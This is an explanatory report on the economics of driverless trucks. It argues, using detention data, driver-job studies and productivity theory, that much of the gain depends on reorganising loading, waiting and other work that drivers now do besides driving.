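# Why the productivity gains from autonomous vehicles depend on reorganising the work around them

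## How a truck trip works and what a driverless vehicle changes

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck in which a computer steers, brakes and finds the route. Several companies now run such vehicles for hire on American roads, some with nobody inside. Their economic appeal is that they could save drivers' pay, which is a large part of the cost of moving goods and people. But drivers also inspect the vehicle, wait at warehouses, secure loads, sign papers and help passengers, and somebody or something has to take over that work when the driver goes. This report examines the claim that most of the productivity gain arrives only when firms change who does those tasks, where, when and under what contract. This is called business-process reorganisation. The opposing view is that driving is the bulk of the job, that much freight already moves in ways that suit a driverless truck, and that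 any remaining reorganisation is small or will come quickly.

### One load, from booking to signature

Suppose a drinks company has a full trailer of cans to send from Fort Worth to El Paso, about 600 miles away. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, added this run to its driverless routes in late 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. The drinks company's shipping clerk books the load with a trucking company (a carrier), directly or through a broker, and agrees a price and a pickup time. A dispatcher at the carrier then picks a driver and a tractor, the front unit that pulls the trailer.

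The driver starts the day by inspecting the brakes, tyres, lights and coupling, then drives a short distance to the warehouse, checks in at the gate and reverses into a dock. Warehouse staff usually load the pallets by forklift while the driver waits and perhaps counts them. The driver then secures the load and signs for it. Truckers call it live loading when the truck stays at the dock until the trailer is full. The alternative is drop-and-hook, in which the driver leaves an empty trailer and takes one the warehouse has already filled. This takes minutes, while live loading can take hours, but somebody has to own the spare trailers and find a yard to keep them in.

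The highway leg is nearly all driving, with stops for fuel and weigh stations. At El Paso the driver checks in again, waits for a dock, and stands by while the receiver's staff or a hired crew unload (some drivers do it themselves). A clerk counts the goods, notes any damage and signs the delivery receipt, and the carrier can then send its bill. Because the driver is there, the driver also does ad hoc labour that appears on no schedule, such as re-securing a load that has shifted or settling a dispute over a missing pallet.

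Waiting is expensive largely because the law limits drivers' hours. According to the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from FMCSA, the federal truck-safety agency, drivers who have had 10 consecutive hours off may drive for at most 11 hours, and may not drive at all beyond the fourteenth hour since coming on duty. Time off in the middle of the day does not normally extend the 14 hours. After eight hours of driving, they must take a 30-minute break from it. They are also limited to 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight, and 34 consecutive hours off resets that count. Loading and unloading use up on-duty hours just as driving does, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

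At an average of 60 miles an hour, the El Paso load needs ten hours of driving, or ten and a half with the break. If the inspection takes half an hour and loading takes two hours, the driver arrives 13 hours into the day with an hour to spare. If loading takes four hours, the 14-hour window closes with the truck about 60 miles short of El Paso, and the driver must stop for ten hours. The two extra hours of loading therefore make the delivery twelve hours late. The carrier can usually charge the customer for detention, which is time at the site beyond an agreed allowance, typically two hours, but the fee does not restore the lost working time. If the driver is off duty for at least two hours of the wait and also spends at least seven hours in the truck's sleeper berth, neither period counts against the 14 hours, provided the two add up to ten.

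### What Level 4 takes away

The driverless trucks now in service are Level 4 vehicles on the scale drawn up by SAE International, an engineering standards body. They drive themselves with no human ready to take over, but only on set roads and in set conditions, whereas at Level 2 a person must watch the road throughout. With nobody aboard, the truck is free from the hours-of-service rules, but there is also nobody to re-strap the load. The set roads have mostly been highways, so developers have planned around transfer hubs, which are yards near a highway. A local driver brings the trailer to the driverless truck at one hub, and another local driver collects it at the far end.

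Earlier plans kept a person in the cab. In October 2016 the start-up Otto sent a truck carrying about 52,000 cans of beer 120 miles down a Colorado interstate with the driver sitting in the back of the cab. Companies then expected drivers to take their rest breaks in the sleeper berth while the truck kept moving, according to the Richmond Fed's *Robots for the Long Haul* (2017). The driver could still deal with a blown tyre or a dock clerk, but companies would have to pay a wage for every truck on the move.

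When a truck has no driver, other people must do the rest of the driver's work. *How Self-Driving Trucks Could Create New Jobs*, a trade-press article published in Transport Topics before the first commercial launch, described how developers planned to divide it. Hub staff would inspect, couple and fuel the trucks, roadside crews would handle breakdowns, and office staff would provide remote assistance, advising vehicles in situations they could not resolve. "The whole logistics chain is built around the things that the driver does," Don Lepard of the developer Kodiak Robotics told the publication. Under this plan, local drivers in ordinary trucks would still serve customers' docks, and they would still wait during live loading unless the customer switched to drop-and-hook.

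How much this matters depends on the kind of haulage. The El Paso load is truckload carriage, in which one customer's full trailer goes straight from origin to destination, so the driver deals with another company's dock at both ends. A less-than-truckload carrier collects a few pallets each from many customers, sorts them at its own terminals and runs mixed trailers between those terminals, often overnight. Parcel companies do much the same with boxes. On terminal-to-terminal runs, the carrier's own staff load the trailers and the driver mainly hooks up, drives and unhooks, so a driverless truck could probably take over with little rearrangement. Delivery rounds, where a driver carries each box to a door, are much harder to automate. Port haulage moves containers short distances between a port and a warehouse or rail yard, so there is little highway driving to automate, and drivers spend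 much of the day queuing at gates.

### Three measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour of human work. With two hours at each dock, the El Paso load takes about 15 hours of the driver's time, or 40 miles of delivered freight per hour worked. Now let a driverless truck do the highway leg while local drivers still wait at both docks. Allowing half an hour for inspection, four hours for the docks and a guessed two hours for hub work and local driving, the total is six and a half hours, and the figure rises to about 92 miles per hour worked. If both customers also switch to drop-and-hook, the total falls to two and a half hours and the figure reaches 240. (Warehouse staff are left out throughout.)

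Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs, labour and capital together. It can stay flat while labour productivity rises sharply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the load costs the carrier $1,500, of which $500 is labour. Automation cuts the labour to $200 but adds $300 of sensors, computers and software per load. Labour productivity is now two and a half times as high, but total factor productivity is unchanged because the carrier still uses $1,500 of inputs to deliver one load. Total factor productivity rises if the same equipment carries more loads each week.

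That makes utilisation important. This is the share of the day a vehicle spends earning money rather than parked or waiting. A truck with one driver that spends ten hours of every 24 on the road to El Paso has a utilisation of 42 per cent.

### Which gains depend on the dock

A driverless vehicle can add value by using fewer hours of labour, running more hours a day, and crashing less or burning less fuel. Slow docks affect these gains differently.

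The labour saving depends partly on changing how docks work, and more so on short runs than on long ones. On the El Paso load, automating the highway driving saves eight and a half hours of work with the docks unchanged, and drop-and-hook saves another four, so roughly two-thirds of the saving needs no change at the customer's site. Dallas to Houston is only about 240 miles, or four hours of driving. Under the same assumptions, automation alone saves two hours there and drop-and-hook saves four, so two-thirds of the saving depends on changes at the dock. Real docks and hubs will differ from these round numbers, but the pattern should hold because waiting time at the dock does not fall when the trip is shorter.

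Running hours are more sensitive to turnaround time. A driverless truck shuttling between Fort Worth and El Paso, with a load each way and an hour's turnaround at each end, would be on the road for 20 hours in every 22, a utilisation of 91 per cent. With four-hour turnarounds, the figure would be 71 per cent. Between Dallas and Houston, the same turnaround times would give 80 and 50 per cent. Slow docks therefore waste much of the truck's potential, and each wasted hour costs more when the truck carries expensive hardware. Yet even with slow docks, utilisation on the El Paso run is far above a lone driver's 42 per cent, which counts against the strong form of the claim. Two extra hours at the dock also make a driverless truck only two hours late, whereas they made the human driver twelve hours late.

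These figures are upper limits that assume freight in both directions and docks that open at night. Actual mileage so far is lower. AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock*, an investor site's digest of company reports, reports that the carrier Werner's Aurora-driven trucks average more than 4,000 miles a week. At 60 miles an hour that is about 67 hours on the road, nearly all of the 70 duty hours that a lone driver may work in eight days before having to stop driving. But 4,000 miles is little more than half of the 7,200 miles a week that four-hour turnarounds would permit on the El Paso run. It is unclear from the average alone whether docks, demand or cautious scheduling account for the gap.

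Safety gains and fuel savings come from the driving itself and hardly depend on how trucks are loaded and unloaded. Crashes involving large trucks killed 4,067 people in the United States in 2015, and 27 per cent of the fatal crashes happened on interstates, according to figures the Richmond Fed gathered. It is less certain how many of these crashes a better driver would prevent. In a 2008 federal study, the car or its driver caused 56 per cent of the crashes between cars and trucks, and 27 per cent involved brake problems in the truck. Whoever inspects and maintains the truck has to catch bad brakes, so part of the safety gain does depend on the driver's non-driving work, though not on loading. Fuel made up 30 to 40 per cent of carriers' operating costs in the years before 2016, so a 10 per cent improvement in fuel economy would have cut total costs by about 3 per cent, whatever happened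 at the warehouse.

Companies could also reorganise their warehouse networks as well as their loading docks. Michael Watson, a supply chain consultant, told the Richmond Fed that a large manufacturer may have only two to five warehouses nationwide, partly because shipping to them is expensive. With cheaper trucking, it could open many small ones and deliver faster. The benefits would go largely to the trucking industry's customers, and building the warehouses would take years.

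### Deployment in late 2026

Aurora began the first commercial driverless heavy-truck service on public roads around the start of May 2025, between Dallas and Houston (Barros, 2025, *Aurora’s driverless trucks begin customer deliveries in Texas*). It had five trucks operating that October (Transport Topics, 2025, *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*), and by June 2026 its trucks had covered 440,000 miles (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). On 29 July 2026 Aurora (2026) announced a second fleet running with nobody behind the wheel and a target of 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, a tiny number compared with the 1.8 million heavy-truck drivers in the Richmond Fed's 2017 article. Robotaxis are much further along. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American service, gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September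 2026, or about 357,000 a week, though its cars carried no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

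## What drivers do besides driving: job surveys, time records and fieldwork

The El Paso example used round numbers for inspecting, loading and waiting. Better numbers are hard to find because no single source covers the whole working day for many drivers. Federal job surveys list what employers require of drivers but do not time the tasks. Electronic logs time driving well but everything else poorly. Researchers who have driven trucks have seen whole days of work, but only their own and those of a few other drivers.

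### How many drivers there are and what their jobs require

Forecasts of mass unemployment among truckers often assume that the US has three million or more drivers. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), who worked at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the underlying counts, argued in *Truck-Driving Jobs* that this figure is far too high. The three million is the 2016 total for a broad occupational category that includes van drivers and "driver/sales workers", who sell goods along a delivery route. Only 1.7 million people in the category drove heavy or tractor-trailer trucks, according to *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*, an account of the study in the trucking magazine Land Line.

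The job statistics do not separate long-haul from local drivers, so Gittleman and Monaco took the split from the Vehicle Inventory and Use Survey, in which truck owners report how far their vehicles usually travel. They estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 people drove heavy trucks over long distances (reprinted in Boing Boing's *Vast majority of truck-driving jobs are not under threat from automation*, 2019). The latest survey then available was from 2002, so the estimate depends on the mix of long and short trips having barely changed since. If online shopping has shortened the typical trip, the real number is lower.

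Gittleman and Monaco also argued that the non-driving work will last. The main tasks they listed were checking the vehicle, following safety procedures, inspecting loads, keeping logs and securing cargo. They used the Occupational Requirements Survey, which records what jobs demand of workers, to show how physical the work is. More than 80 per cent of tractor-trailer jobs require medium or heavy strength, and 42 per cent require heavy strength, mostly because of loading and unloading. Across the economy, 38 per cent of jobs require only sedentary or light effort. When they wrote, machines that load or unload trucks were not being widely tested. A pallet jack, a wheeled hand lift, makes the work lighter, but somebody still has to push it. Sensors can detect a soft tyre or an unbalanced load, but a person has to fix the problem.

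Gittleman and Monaco expected automation to reach long-haul trucking first because highway driving is simpler than city driving, and developers such as Waymo and Starsky Robotics planned to automate the highway miles and leave the first and last miles to people. Local drivers deal with city streets and do a wider mix of tasks, and most truck-driving jobs are local. Gittleman and Monaco also expected problems with breakdowns, cargo theft and differing state laws. They concluded that Level 4 trucks "will not come close to eliminating the need for all drivers".

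This is good evidence against the forecasts of millions of lost jobs, but weaker evidence about how much reorganisation a driverless highway truck needs, because the strength figures average over all 1.7 million tractor-trailer drivers. Most of them work locally, and a long-haul driver's day could look quite different.

### Long-distance drivers rarely touch the freight

Steve Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has worked as a truck driver for his research, looked at long-distance driving separately in *Driverless?* (2018) and reported that truckload drivers there rarely load, unload or look after special kinds of freight. He interviewed engineers, carriers, drivers, investors and union officials, and rated each part of the industry on the features that would help or hinder a driverless truck. The table gives his ratings for five of them, with his estimate of the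 jobs at risk.

| Type of trucking | Uninterrupted highway driving | Non-driving tasks | Customer's or carrier's site | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance truckload, ordinary or refrigerated trailers | Extensive | Minimal | Large warehouses | 211,000 |
| Less-than-truckload and parcel, between terminals | Extensive | Minimal | The carrier's own terminals | 83,000 |
| Specialised loads, such as flatbeds and tankers | Significant to extensive | Significant to extensive | Varied commercial sites | None counted |
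| Port haulage | Minimal to significant | Minimal | Large warehouses | None counted |
| Local pickup and delivery | Minimal | Significant to extensive | Businesses and homes | None counted |

Viscelli estimated most of the 294,000 jobs from carriers' revenue, because no dataset counts drivers by type of trucking. The trade paper Transport Topics listed 86 carriers that haul full loads in ordinary box trailers, with about $30.5 billion of revenue from that business. He found that five carriers that do almost nothing else earned about $174,000 per driver, which implies 175,000 drivers across the 86. The same method gives 36,000 drivers of refrigerated trailers and 127,000 less-than-truckload drivers, of whom he assumed that 40 per cent, or 51,000, run between terminals. For parcels, he instead counted the tractors at UPS and FedEx and estimated 32,000 drivers.

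Some of these steps are rough. Viscelli left out one similar carrier, Heartland Express, because its reported numbers looked wrong to him. Including it would cut revenue per driver to about $153,000 and raise the box-trailer count to about 200,000. The share of less-than-truckload drivers who run between terminals varies from about 20 to 45 per cent among carriers, so that group could number anywhere from 25,000 to 57,000. The total also leaves out smaller carriers, which he thought would struggle to pay for driverless trucks. The two numbers are so close partly by luck, because Viscelli estimated how many jobs firms could profitably automate, whereas Gittleman and Monaco counted everyone who drives a heavy truck over long distances.

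The two studies conflict less on freight handling than they seem to. Tractor-trailer driving as a whole is heavy work, but the part that driverless trucks will reach first involves little lifting. That favours the view that a driverless truck can take over without much rearrangement of the work around it.

The drivers who do handle freight often work for the company that owns it. Most drivers in private fleets, which manufacturers and retailers run to carry their own goods, travel from distribution centres to stores. Viscelli expected these runs to involve city driving and unloading, and so to be safe from automation for some time.

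*Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (George Baker and Thomas Hubbard, 2003) helps to explain why some shippers own trucks. Baker and Hubbard studied American hauls between 1987 and 1997, when firms were fitting trucks with on-board computers. Computers that let the owner check how the driver had driven shifted hauls towards shippers' own fleets, while those that helped dispatchers locate trucks and assign loads shifted hauls towards outside carriers. Baker and Hubbard concluded that ownership depends partly on what the driver's job includes. Careful cargo handling and good customer service are hard to specify in a contract with an outside carrier, so a shipper that wants them has a reason to employ the driver directly.

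If Baker and Hubbard are right, a company that stops using drivers also loses one of its reasons for owning trucks. Viscelli thought some private fleets might buy cheaper driverless service from outside carriers for their long-distance runs. Somebody at the store would then have to unload the trucks under a new contract, which is business-process reorganisation in the sense used here. The computers in Baker and Hubbard's study assisted drivers rather than replacing them, so applying their findings to driverless trucks goes beyond their evidence.

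Viscelli called it the Jetsons fallacy to put driverless trucks into today's freight network and change nothing else, after the 1962 cartoon about a family that had flying cars and a robot maid but otherwise lived like a 1950s household. His example was Walmart, which placed its stores and distribution centres so that a driver could make the round trip in a day. A driverless truck can go twice as far because it doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest, so he expected Walmart to keep fewer centres, spaced further apart, and to hold less stock. The supply chain consultant quoted by the Richmond Fed expected cheap trucking to lead manufacturers to open many small warehouses. Both could be right, because a manufacturer with three warehouses starts from a very different position than a retailer with a national network.

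### Where the hours go

Even if long-distance drivers seldom load freight, they may spend much of their working time on things other than driving. Using a 2015 paper by the carrier J.B. Hunt, Viscelli put driving at perhaps half of total working time in many of the jobs he considered most at risk. His sketch of a typical 500-mile load gives a similar share. The highway part takes about nine hours, and delivering the load and collecting the next one takes another six to eight, much of it spent waiting, so highway driving makes up 53 to 60 per cent of the cycle.

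Researchers at the MIT FreightLab measured driving time from the electronic logs of roughly 4,000 long-distance drivers at two carriers, one mid-sized and one large, in snapshots taken between 2016 and 2020. Correll (2021) reported the results to a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of David HC Correll, PhD*. The drivers averaged 6.5 hours of driving per working day, against the legal maximum of 11, and Correll concluded that the country leaves 40 per cent of its trucking capacity unused. The industry said it was short of 80,000 drivers, or about 4.4 per cent of the workforce. Correll calculated that 18 more minutes of driving a day from each existing driver would have filled the gap.

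The 40 per cent is probably too high. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *Are you your trucker's keeper?*, the same research gives 6.5 to 7 hours per calendar day, which would include days off. In that case 11 hours is the wrong yardstick, since anyone who drove 11 hours every day would reach the 70-hour limit on the seventh day. Seventy hours in eight days works out at 8.75 a day, and inspections and loading have to fit into that too. Measured against 8.75 hours, the unused share is about a quarter at most. (The 34-hour reset allows somewhat more driving, which would raise it a little.)

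Correll blamed the loading docks. In thousands of appointment records from carriers, brokers and shippers, drivers who arrived between about five or six in the morning and two or three in the afternoon got through much faster than those who arrived at other times. He also found that when pay per mile rose, drivers drove more from Friday to Sunday but no more from Tuesday to Thursday. He took this to mean that the docks were already limiting them in midweek. He thinks warehouses can load quickly but staff themselves to do so for only a third of the day or less.

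Nights may also be slow because some trucks that arrive outside normal hours are early, late or without an appointment. Whatever the cause, a driverless truck that runs around the clock will reach many docks at the slowest times. Correll found the same daily cycle for drop-and-hook visits as for live loading, so having a loaded trailer ready does not solve the problem if nobody is on shift to release it.

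The most detailed recent figures on detention are in *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024), by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the research arm of the trucking industry's main trade association. ATRI surveyed carriers and drivers about 2023. It counted detention from the two-hour mark, when two-thirds of the carriers that charge for detention start charging. Carriers reported what share of their stops overran and by how much. To estimate annual detention, ATRI took the medians, assumed the middle of each range (an hour and a half for a stop that overran by one to two hours) and multiplied by the number of stops in a typical year.

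| Type of trucking | Stops per week | Detention per driver, hours a year | Mileage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerated | 5 | 209 | 7.5% |
| Truckload, ordinary trailers | 8 | 173 | 7.4% |
| Specialised | 10 | 117.5 | 5.8% |

Multiplying this by 873,000 trucks, a figure ATRI took from the 2021 vehicle survey, gives more than 135 million hours a year. ATRI left out less-than-truckload carriers because they rarely see detention as a problem. That fits the idea that terminal-to-terminal runs would need the least rearranging.

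The lost mileage assumes that carriers could fill every freed hour with paying freight, which is optimistic when demand is slack. But detention is only part of the time a truck spends at docks, because it excludes the first two hours of each stop. ATRI's figures give rough limits on the total. A truckload driver makes about 400 stops a year, and about a third of them, 134, run past two hours. Those stops take up 268 hours before detention begins and 173 hours of detention. The total is therefore about 440 hours if the other stops took no time, and about 970 if they each took the full two hours. By comparison, the average truckload truck covered 87,280 miles in 2023, which is about 2,170 hours of driving at ATRI's average speed of 40 miles an hour.

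On these figures, driving takes up 69 to 83 per cent of the time a truckload driver spends driving or at a dock. J.B. Hunt's 50 per cent is lower, perhaps because its total also includes inspections, fuelling and waiting for the next assignment. If driving is four-fifths of the job, a carrier that automates it gets most of the labour saving without changing the work at the docks, but if driving is half, much of the saving depends on what happens to the rest of the work.

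Drivers' logs are not a reliable measure of non-driving time and probably understate it, because drivers have reasons to misreport it. Electronic devices record when the truck is moving, but the driver enters what happened while it stood still. Most long-distance drivers earn by the mile, and time they log as on duty counts against their weekly limit. Viscelli wrote that many work 80 hours a week or more and get around the limits by misreporting waiting and other non-driving work. Karen Levy, a sociologist who spent years among truckers, described the same pressure in *Data Driven* (2022). She argued that electronic logs tightened enforcement of the hours rules without changing the pay system that led drivers to break them.

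Better data on waiting would have to come from the docks. The US transport department's inspector general, in *Estimates Show Commercial Driver Detention Increases Crash Risks and Costs* (2018), found that no accurate industry-wide figures on detention existed. ATRI found that most carriers know how long a truck was at a site but not how much of that time was delay. The inspector general did estimate that adding 15 minutes to the average stop raises the expected crash rate by 6.2 per cent, probably because drivers are tired or hurried. A driverless truck would avoid such crashes even if the dock stayed as slow.

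Removing the driver would also eliminate two other costs of detention, without any change at the warehouse. Of the truckload drivers ATRI surveyed, 52 per cent had run out of legal working time at a customer's site at least once in 2023, and 15 per cent had done so more than ten times. About a third of all drivers had at some point left a job because of long or badly paid detention, which costs carriers money in recruiting and training.

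It is less clear who would pay to speed up the docks. Food Logistics' *Driver Detention Equates to Supply Chain Inefficiencies, Lost Driver Pay, Driver Turnover* reported from the ATRI study that 94.5 per cent of fleets charge for detention but collect on fewer than half of their invoices. ATRI put the industry's losses in 2023 at $3.6 billion in direct expenses and $11.5 billion in lost productivity. As long as warehouses can pass most of the cost of delay to carriers, they have little reason to hire night staff. A carrier with an expensive driverless truck stuck at the dock would have more reason to insist on payment or turn down slow customers. Detention is less common on contract freight, at 33.8 per cent of stops, than on freight booked load by load on the open market, at 42.5 per cent. Early driverless fleets that serve regular customers on fixed routes may therefore face fewer delays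 than the average truck.

### Work, waiting and being on hand

When drivers aren't driving, they are doing necessary work, waiting, or staying on hand in case something goes wrong. Each of these affects the economics of a driverless truck differently.

Some of drivers' non-driving time goes on work that someone must still do, such as coupling the trailer or carrying goods into a store. The people who take it over may be better or worse at it than the driver was. A mechanic who inspects trucks all day in a yard is probably quicker than a driver who does it once each morning, but a warehouse worker who sees one driverless truck a week is probably no quicker than a driver. Viscelli thought that driverless trucks going all the way to the dock would suit only customers large enough to keep trained staff there.

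Waiting requires no work, so a carrier pays no wages while a driverless truck waits at the dock. The truck is still tied up, though, and needs somewhere to park. Drivers told ATRI that about half of customers' sites do not let them park while they wait to load or unload. A driver can look for a lay-by or a truck stop, but a driverless truck would need an agreed place. Where local drivers bring the trailers in from transfer hubs, they do the waiting instead, and Viscelli feared that these new jobs would resemble port haulage, with low pay and long unpaid queues. Low pay would also weaken the carrier's incentive to shorten the queues.

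Being on hand is the hardest part of a driver's job to measure. Dan Hanson, who had worked in automation for 20 years, described it well in a comment on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Will truckers be automated?*, 2018). He pointed out that drivers check that the goods they collect match the paperwork, deal with officials at weigh stations and notice early signs of mechanical trouble. If the truck handles oddly, the driver stops to find out whether a tyre has blown or the load has moved. If it breaks down, the driver puts out flares and calls for help. Even a driver asleep in the cab is guarding the cargo. Drivers who own their trucks also know which customers pay on time, which docks are awkward to reverse into and where to find a load for the trip home.

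This is one man's account, and it gives more attention to things that go wrong. Hanson also predicted that automation would slow down once firms had automated the easy jobs. That has not held for highway driving, since trucks now run between Texas cities with nobody aboard. His warning about the surrounding work has held up better. He had seen factories take years to digitise a single paper process because nobody had written down what the workers actually did. Trucking companies may have the same problem when they try to list everything their drivers do.

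Job surveys capture very little of what drivers do besides driving. According to Land Line, the Occupational Requirements Survey classes 77 per cent of tractor-trailer jobs as needing only straightforward decisions from set choices, and 16 per cent as requiring the driver to assess situations and possible outcomes. That fairly describes an ordinary day, but having a driver on hand matters on the other days. Time records also miss this work, because they log a driver listening for a strange noise as driving and one asleep beside a valuable load as resting. When a driver tightens a strap before the load shifts, there is no incident to record. Fieldworkers see these things but cannot say how often they happen across the country.

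Rare events need not cause much delay on average. Suppose a load shifts once in 50 trips and a driver can fix it in half an hour. That takes 36 seconds of the driver's time per trip, too little to show up in any survey. If a driverless truck had to wait three hours for a roadside crew instead, it would lose about four minutes per trip, which is trivial on a ten-hour run. But if a problem needed a person once in every five trips, the same wait would average 36 minutes per trip, plus the crew's wages, and the carrier would have to redesign its operation around the problem.

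The cost also depends on how far away help is. A carrier that runs 50 driverless trucks on one highway can keep a crew within an hour of all of them. If the same trucks were spread over 20 states, each crew would have few breakdowns to attend and long drives to reach them.

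## The economic theory: why replacing one task is not enough

The labour a driverless truck saves depends first on how much of the job is driving. Economists have also studied why the gain from automating one task can depend on changes to other tasks, and why such gains may show up late in official statistics.

### The ceiling on the labour saving

Suppose driving takes up a share s of the labour hours behind a delivery. If a machine does all the driving and the other work stays the same, the carrier moves the same freight with 1 − s of the hours, so output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If driving is half the work, as J.B. Hunt's figures suggested, output per hour can at most double. If it is 69 to 83 per cent, the range from ATRI's figures, the limit is a factor of 3.2 to 5.9. This limit rises steeply as s approaches one, doubling from 5 to 10 as s goes from 80 to 90 per cent.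 Terminal-to-terminal runs therefore have the most to gain without any other change.

New support work reduces the maximum productivity gain. If inspection, coupling and remote assistance add hours equal to a fraction a of the old total, the factor becomes 1/(1 − s + a). With s at 80 per cent and a at 10 per cent, the gain falls from 5 to 3.3. With s at 50 per cent, the same support work reduces it only from 2 to 1.7.

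Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, illustrates it with a project in which writing the design takes a fifth of the time. A tool that writes 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast tool by 1.25. The paper adds the caveat that overlapping two stages can shorten a project even if the total work stays the same. In trucking, drop-and-hook does this. Warehouse staff take just as long to fill the trailer, but they do it while the truck is earning money elsewhere.

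A carrier reaches the ceiling only if it can buy the remaining hours of work separately. Nobody can load in Dallas and unload in Houston without travelling between them, and a driver who rides along to do both jobs costs as much as before. So even this limited gain requires the carrier to find someone at each end who is either paid by the hour or shared among many trucks.

### Two changes at once

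Suppose a load needs four hours of driving, plus four hours of loading and unloading if the customers use live loading, or half an hour if they use drop-and-hook. A human driver has a 14-hour day with at most 11 hours of driving. A driverless truck runs for 22 hours a day and spends the other two on fuel and maintenance. With live loading, each load takes eight hours, so the human averages 1.75 loads a day and the driverless truck 2.75. With drop-and-hook, each load takes four and a half hours. The human could fit 3.1 loads into 14 hours but reaches the driving limit at 2.75, while the driverless truck averages 4.9.

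| Arrangement | Loads per truck per day | Labour hours per load | Cost per load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, live loading | 1.75 | 8 | $354 |
| Driverless, live loading | 2.75 | 4 | $265 |
| Human driver, drop-and-hook | 2.75 | 4.5 | $208 |
| Driverless, drop-and-hook | 4.9 | 0.5 | $97 |

Each change alone adds one load a day. Together they add 3.1, so the carrier gets 1.1 of those loads only if it makes both changes. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call two changes complements when making one raises the gain from making the other. About 0.8 of the extra 1.1 loads arises because a truck that works 22 hours can fit more loads into the time saved by faster docks than a truck that works 14. The rest arises because human drivers reach their 11-hour limit before they can use all the time that faster docks save.

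Going driverless alone delivers about half of the joint gain when the drive takes ten hours, compared with a third when it takes four. On the ten-hour drive, the human carries 1 load a day with live loading and 1.1 with drop-and-hook, and the driverless truck carries 1.6 and 2.1. Daily figures also understate the driverless truck's advantage, because the human would reach the 70-hour limit after five such days, while the driverless truck could keep going.

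The result is different for labour hours, where the savings simply add up. The table includes the time of someone attending the driverless truck at the dock, but not that of warehouse staff. Automation alone saves 4 hours per load, drop-and-hook alone saves 3.5, and together they save 7.5. Yet loads per labour hour rise by a factor of 2 with automation, 1.8 with drop-and-hook and 16 with both. The factor of 16 is not strong evidence of complementarity, because it is so large mostly as a result of dividing by only half an hour of labour per load. If each driverless load also needed half an hour of support work, the factor would drop from 16 to 8, although the saving would only fall from 7.5 hours to 7.

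A carrier cares about cost, so the last column of the table applies invented prices of $30 for an hour of labour, $200 a day for an ordinary truck and $400 a day for a driverless one. The two changes save $257 together, while their separate savings add up to $235, so the complementarity is worth $22, or less than a tenth of the total. It exists only because a driverless truck costs more to keep waiting than an ordinary one. If both cost the same per day, the two savings would overlap and the total would be smaller than the sum of the separate savings. On these numbers, the changes become complements in cost only if a driverless truck costs at least 30 per cent more per day.

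The strength of the effect depends on how the carrier uses its trucks. A carrier with a fixed amount of freight can make either change alone and get most of that change's value. A carrier that can fill every truck it owns gains far more from making both. At the example's prices, drop-and-hook alone saves more than automation alone on a short haul. Many customers still use live loading, probably because drop-and-hook has large costs that the example leaves out, such as spare trailers and yard space. Those costs would be just as large for a driverless fleet.

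### Weak links and O-rings

Loading matters in that example only because it takes time. Michael Kremer's O-ring model, published in 1993 and named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, deals with quality. In the model, making a product takes several steps, and its value depends on the quality of all the steps multiplied together. Improving one step is therefore worth more when the others go well. If a trip has five steps (inspection, loading, driving, paperwork and handover) and each goes right 95 per cent of the time, the whole trip goes right 77 per cent of the time. A perfect automated driver would raise that to 81 per cent. If people did the other four steps perfectly, the same driver would raise the share of trips that go right from 95 to 100 per cent.

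The theory fits some of a driver's tasks better than others. A badly secured load can ruin a trip however well the truck drives, but a missing signature only delays billing.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model on a related idea. In their model every task is essential, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, explained the idea simply in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu in Asterisk magazine. Suppose machines take over half of the tasks. If the workers who used to do them sit idle, the other half takes as long as before and the whole process is no faster. If those workers retrain and join the people doing the remaining tasks, these take half the time and output doubles. This matches 1/(1 − s) with s at one half, because the formula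 assumes that people freed by automation go on to do other useful work. A highway driver who retires instead of moving to a warehouse's night shift does nothing to relieve the shortage that holds trucks up.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the weak-links idea to derive a more general ceiling for the whole economy. They let machines do a set of tasks without limit and hold the output of every other task fixed. Total output is then multiplied by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Here s is the automated tasks' share of costs rather than hours, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is one half, the formula reduces to the simple ceiling. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, which makes the gain smaller. In their example, unlimited automation of a third of the economy would raise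 output by 18 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if σ were one half.

For a single load, σ is close to zero, because extra driving can't get a trailer loaded. A carrier has more flexibility across all its loads. It can take longer hauls, which use more driving for every hour at a dock, or leave the slowest customers to its competitors. If carriers find enough long hauls or customers with faster docks, slow docks will hold back driverless trucks much less than the theory suggests. That should be easiest while fleets are small, because a carrier with 50 driverless trucks can pick its customers in a way that an industry with half a million cannot.

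Jones and Tonetti support their low value of σ with the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. If computers cannot easily replace other inputs, their share of spending should shrink in this way as computing gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they used for the old ones, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This supports the view that a better machine for one task raises productivity less than extending machines to more tasks.

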